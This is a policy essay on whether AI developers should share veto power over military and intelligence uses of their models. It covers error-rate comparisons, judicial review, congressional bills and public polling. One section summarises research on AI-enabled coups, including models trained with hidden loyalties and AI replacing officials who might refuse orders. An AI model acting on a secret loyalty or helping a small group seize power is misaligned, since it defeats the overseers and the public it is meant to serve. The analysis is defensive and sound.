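The usual objection to a developer's veto is that nobody elected the developer. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a company's board and its founder's conscience become "the de facto rule-setter" for military technology. The strength of this objection depends on what the company is doing.

If a company refuses to sell its model to an army, the army is still free to buy another one or build its own. Curt Langlotz thinks private companies shouldn't determine military strategy, but he also thinks the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence because it disagrees with the company's values. The objection to companies determining military strategy is stronger if the army has no substitute. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on several of the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Opinio Juris' *The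 Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026).

When a company sets its terms in advance, officials can read them and decline, so if they sign, the government has consented to the limits. A stronger objection is that the public has no part in these contracts. Lawfare calls this "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies settle questions that a legislature would normally debate in public. A contract that allows all lawful uses has the same defect, because the public usually can't read it either.

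Stopping an operation in progress is much harder to justify. Soldiers may already be in danger, nobody has time to install another model, and the developer will not suffer most of the consequences, which Wang calls "authority without consequence". Stopping a search halfway usually does less damage than stopping a raid, so a rule could let a developer interrupt searches but require it to object to a raid before it begins.

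The objection that nobody elected the company would be much weaker if Congress had given the company its veto. Congress could, for example, require a developer's consent for bulk searches of Americans' records, much as it chose to make a telephone company's employee start each wiretap. Critics could still argue that the company would use its veto badly.

### Unlawful orders

Supporters of a developer's veto reply that it may be the last obstacle to an unlawful order. Michele Elam of Stanford, also writing in Langlotz and colleagues, reports that her students ask whether they would be implicated if their own government used their technology to violate human rights. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, argues in the same paper that companies' own choices prevent people from using language models for profiling and surveillance. Officials who want to break the law can also pressure their subordinates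 more easily than they can pressure an outside company.

A company is poorly placed to recognise an unlawful order. It sees little of the evidence, it may not see the government's legal advice, and the lawfulness of a new kind of search is often disputed. A company that is allowed to refuse whatever it considers unlawful will sometimes refuse lawful searches, by mistake or on a pretext. Courts, not companies, have the authority to settle such disputes.

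A developer's refusal could therefore send the request to a judge instead of ending the matter. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, an improper search would get through only if the agency wrongly approved it and then either the developer or the judge did too. If all three judge independently and equally well, the probability is

0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.019.

A proper search would fail if the agency refused it, or if the developer and the judge both did:

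0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.052.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests, 100 of them improper. The last column again gives the break-even ratio against a single key, leaving out any harm from delay.

| Arrangement | Improper requests approved | Proper requests blocked | L ÷ C needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 10 | 495 | – |
| Agency and developer must both approve | 1 | 965 | 52 |
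| A judge reviews the developer's refusals | 1.9 | 519 | 3 |

Sending refusals to a judge keeps most of the protection and avoids nearly all the extra wrong refusals. This also helps when the developer knows little about the case. If the developer approves half of the improper requests and refuses a fifth of the proper ones, the threshold falls from 376 to about 21.

This is weaker than shared consent, since the judge can overrule the developer. It also depends on judges being willing to disagree with security agencies. If the judge wrongly approved half of the improper requests it heard instead of a tenth, 5.5 of the 100 would get through. The judge would hear roughly one request in 21, nearly all of them proper, so the hearings would mostly delay work that should go ahead.

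### Favours, punishment and divided loyalties

Fixed fees would help stop a developer from charging for its consent, but political favours are harder to prevent because nobody needs to ask for them. A company that wants the president's support on an AI bill might approve searches more readily, and one whose staff dislike the president might find more reasons to refuse. The contract could limit refusals to a short list of grounds and require the company to give its reasons in writing when it refuses. An auditor could then check whether the company's refusal rate changed after an election or during contract talks.

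After the court rulings on Anthropic, the Department of War can still exclude a developer from its supply chain for refusing a contract term. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI, reports that former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the department's decision on Anthropic. A law against retaliation would stop the crudest penalties, but it would do little about an official who quietly chose another supplier next time, because that looks like ordinary procurement. If a judge made the final decision, the agency would have less reason to blame the developer, although it might still resent the developer for raising the objection.

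The duty officers who answer the developer's phone may have divided loyalties too. They need security clearances, so many will have worked for the military or an intelligence agency and may hope to return. Others may have joined the company because they oppose military uses. The company could bar its officers from working for the agency for some years after they leave, but this would shrink an already small pool of people who have clearances and understand the models. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving the names of people who challenge a decision only to the supervisor, so that junior staff can object without being punished. Keeping duty officers' names secret in the same way could protect them from pressure by both the developer and the agency.

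### When the developer and the government collude

Collusion between a developer and a government could go far beyond a single improper search. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines an extreme version, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coup leaders have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people could refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader would need far less cooperation.

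They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a model with a secret loyalty that its users would struggle to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for military strategy, weapons design or hacking.

These dangers strengthen the case for a check outside the government, because the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order could be gone. A developer that refused to supply or unlock the models could slow down a president acting alone. But if the developer's chief executive joined the plot, they would hold both keys. A model with a secret loyalty could be even worse, since the agency and the developer's duty officer could honestly approve every request without knowing whom the model served.

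Shared consent would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about if a contract gave one developer and one ministry joint control of the most capable model and shut out everyone else. They recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, auditing models for secret loyalties and setting rules against using AI to help with a coup. This implies that shared consent needs at least one keyholder whom neither the president nor the developer can dismiss. Courts and legislatures would also need capable AI of their own to check what the executive's systems are doing.

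*AI-Enabled Coups* analyses possible scenarios, and no coup has yet taken this form. Everyday collusion seems more likely. An agency might hint that it will renew a contract if the developer's officers stop asking questions, and the developer might loosen a filter without a written agreement. An outside auditor could catch some of this by reading a random sample of approved requests, but not by reading only the refusals. An employee could also catch some of it, given a protected way to report it to a legislative committee.

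### Proposals compared

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes a seven-person company review body, with four members from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments and one independent expert. The body would have ten business days before signature to review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling people, with a possible extension of ten more. It could not block a contract, and the chief executive could override its findings, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would give the number of overrides.

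The framework's ban on untargeted profiling is much stricter than its procedure. Under the ban, a judge must approve the analysis of each person in the United States, and of each citizen or permanent resident anywhere, with no exception for national security. The night-time search would break this rule even if the attack were real, because its purpose is to produce names that no judge has seen. But the review body would have examined the contract months earlier, and nobody would consult it on the night of the search.

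A useful test from Rosenbacke and colleagues requires such proposals to have a named person responsible for each decision, a start date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested. The review body produces a number but has no power to stop anything. Its influence depends on how employees react to its yearly report, which the public might never see.

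A judge could stop a search and is hard for a president to remove. But judges know little about how a model fails, and in secret proceedings they often hear only the government's side. The developer could give the judge a short note on the model's known errors without learning the suspect's name.

An agency's inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct there, already has clearances and access to its records. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Donald Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general are therefore better suited to reviewing searches than to holding the only second key.

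Emergency use followed by mandatory review would suit the two-hour deadline best. Similarly, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance but requires an application to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Britain reviews urgent warrants faster.

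An agency could still call too many searches emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that officials should be allowed to classify a record's contents but never its existence. Under that rule, the public could at least see how many emergencies an agency declared. A sudden increase would give legislators a reason to ask questions, even if they couldn't learn the targets.

| Proposal | Who decides on the night | Can that person stop the search? | Main weakness |
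|---|---|---|---|
| Company review body | The agency, under a contract the body has reviewed | Yes, but has little reason to | Company leaders can override the body |
| Judge's approval | A judge | Yes | May hear only the agency's side |
| Inspector general's approval | An official inside the agency | Yes, if Congress grants the power | The president can dismiss the official |
| Congressional rules alone | The agency, applying the statute | Yes, but has little reason to | The agency interprets its own limits |
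| Emergency use, then review | The agency, with a judge reviewing later | The judge can act only afterwards | The agency may declare false emergencies |

### What Congress has proposed

Congress has come closest to setting limits in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill on defence policy. According to MeriTalk, the House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 12 June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's draft. Both chambers must agree on one text before it goes to the president. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military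 Use of AI* (2026), to include strong limits on AI in the bill.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's draft. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

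These rules would give commanders and operators better control, but none that the association describes gives a developer, judge or other outsider the right to approve a use. The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that comes from the Pentagon's 2023 directive and has never been clearly defined. The office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. On domestic surveillance, the draft is less specific than several senators' bills, so it would do little about the night-time search.

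| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed bill | Set rules for human judgment, testing and records | Senators introduced it on 8 June; the NDAA draft largely follows it |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Keep people responsible for lethal force | The NDAA draft includes substantial parts |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions | The senator introduced it on 2 June; the draft omits the targeting ban |
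| Schiff and Slotkin proposals | Limit military AI, with more specific surveillance protections | Separate proposals in June |
| Wyden bill | Limit government purchases of personal data for domestic intelligence | The senator had introduced it by March |
| Bipartisan Senate bill on AI contractors | Require reporting and create voluntary guidance | News reports on 8 October |

Senator Mark Kelly added his provision to keep people in charge of lethal force during the committee's work (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The October bill deals most directly with developers. It would set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and provide voluntary guidance for them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting would help Congress learn what the department's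 suppliers can see and stop, but it would not give those suppliers a veto. Any separate bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A state can also demand a say over a model's release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers do not generally need the Commission's consent before they release a model, so its power is closer to a one-sided veto than to shared consent. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These powers let a public authority check a developer, but they do not let anyone block a government's own secret searches.

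### What the public thinks

Several polls in early 2026 asked Americans whether companies should be able to limit military uses of their AI. More people favoured company limits than opposed them, but the results varied with the wording of the question.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults, online | Companies may restrict uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% for restrictions, 29% for full access |
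| YouGov, 6–9 March | US adults; article gives no sample size | Companies should be able to restrict military use, or the military should use the tools any way it wants | 44% for restrictions, 25% for the military |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters, online | What should happen if a company objects to certain military uses | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military decides |

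Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found 43 percent of Republicans in favour of company restrictions two days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, YouGov (2026) found 24 percent of Republicans siding with the companies and 47 percent with the military, while Democrats sided with the companies by 64 percent to 10. The questions differed, so the polls do not prove that anyone changed their mind, but some Republicans may have followed the president's lead. If so, support for a developer's veto could reverse when another party holds the White House.

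The compromise option in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) comes closest to shared consent, and 23 percent of respondents chose it. They may, however, have imagined an agreement over the contract rather than a joint decision on each use. When the pollster described the actual dispute, 47 percent sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth. People from military families also sided with Anthropic, by 44 percent to 35 percent.

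Public support for AI surveillance varies with the wording of the question. In the Morning Consult survey, 54 percent called AI-powered "mass surveillance" too dangerous, while 30 percent thought it necessary for safety. But when Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults by telephone in March about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes", 45 percent were in favour and 44 percent against (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An agency would describe the night-time search as surveillance "for security purposes", while its critics would call it "mass surveillance".

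Some of the sponsors also had a position to promote. Morning Consult did its February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and the next day the foundation's vice president, Daniel Castro, called on Congress to intervene. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53 percent of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. The campaign group released the poll to oppose such access. These results broadly match YouGov's, so the sponsors' wording alone is less likely to have produced them.

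No institution has a strong claim to the second key on grounds of public trust. When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent each chose the military and AI companies, and a quarter did not know. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military generally has also fallen, from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent (Seck, 2026, *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). An Associated Press poll in October found little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

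These polls can't settle who should hold the second key. More than half of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and none of the questions described a company employee with two hours to decide whether to approve a secret search. Most military surveillance targets foreigners, whom the polls did not sample. Even if a large majority supported company vetoes, that would not show that a developer's officers can tell a proper search from an improper one. That ability should be tested with planted requests.
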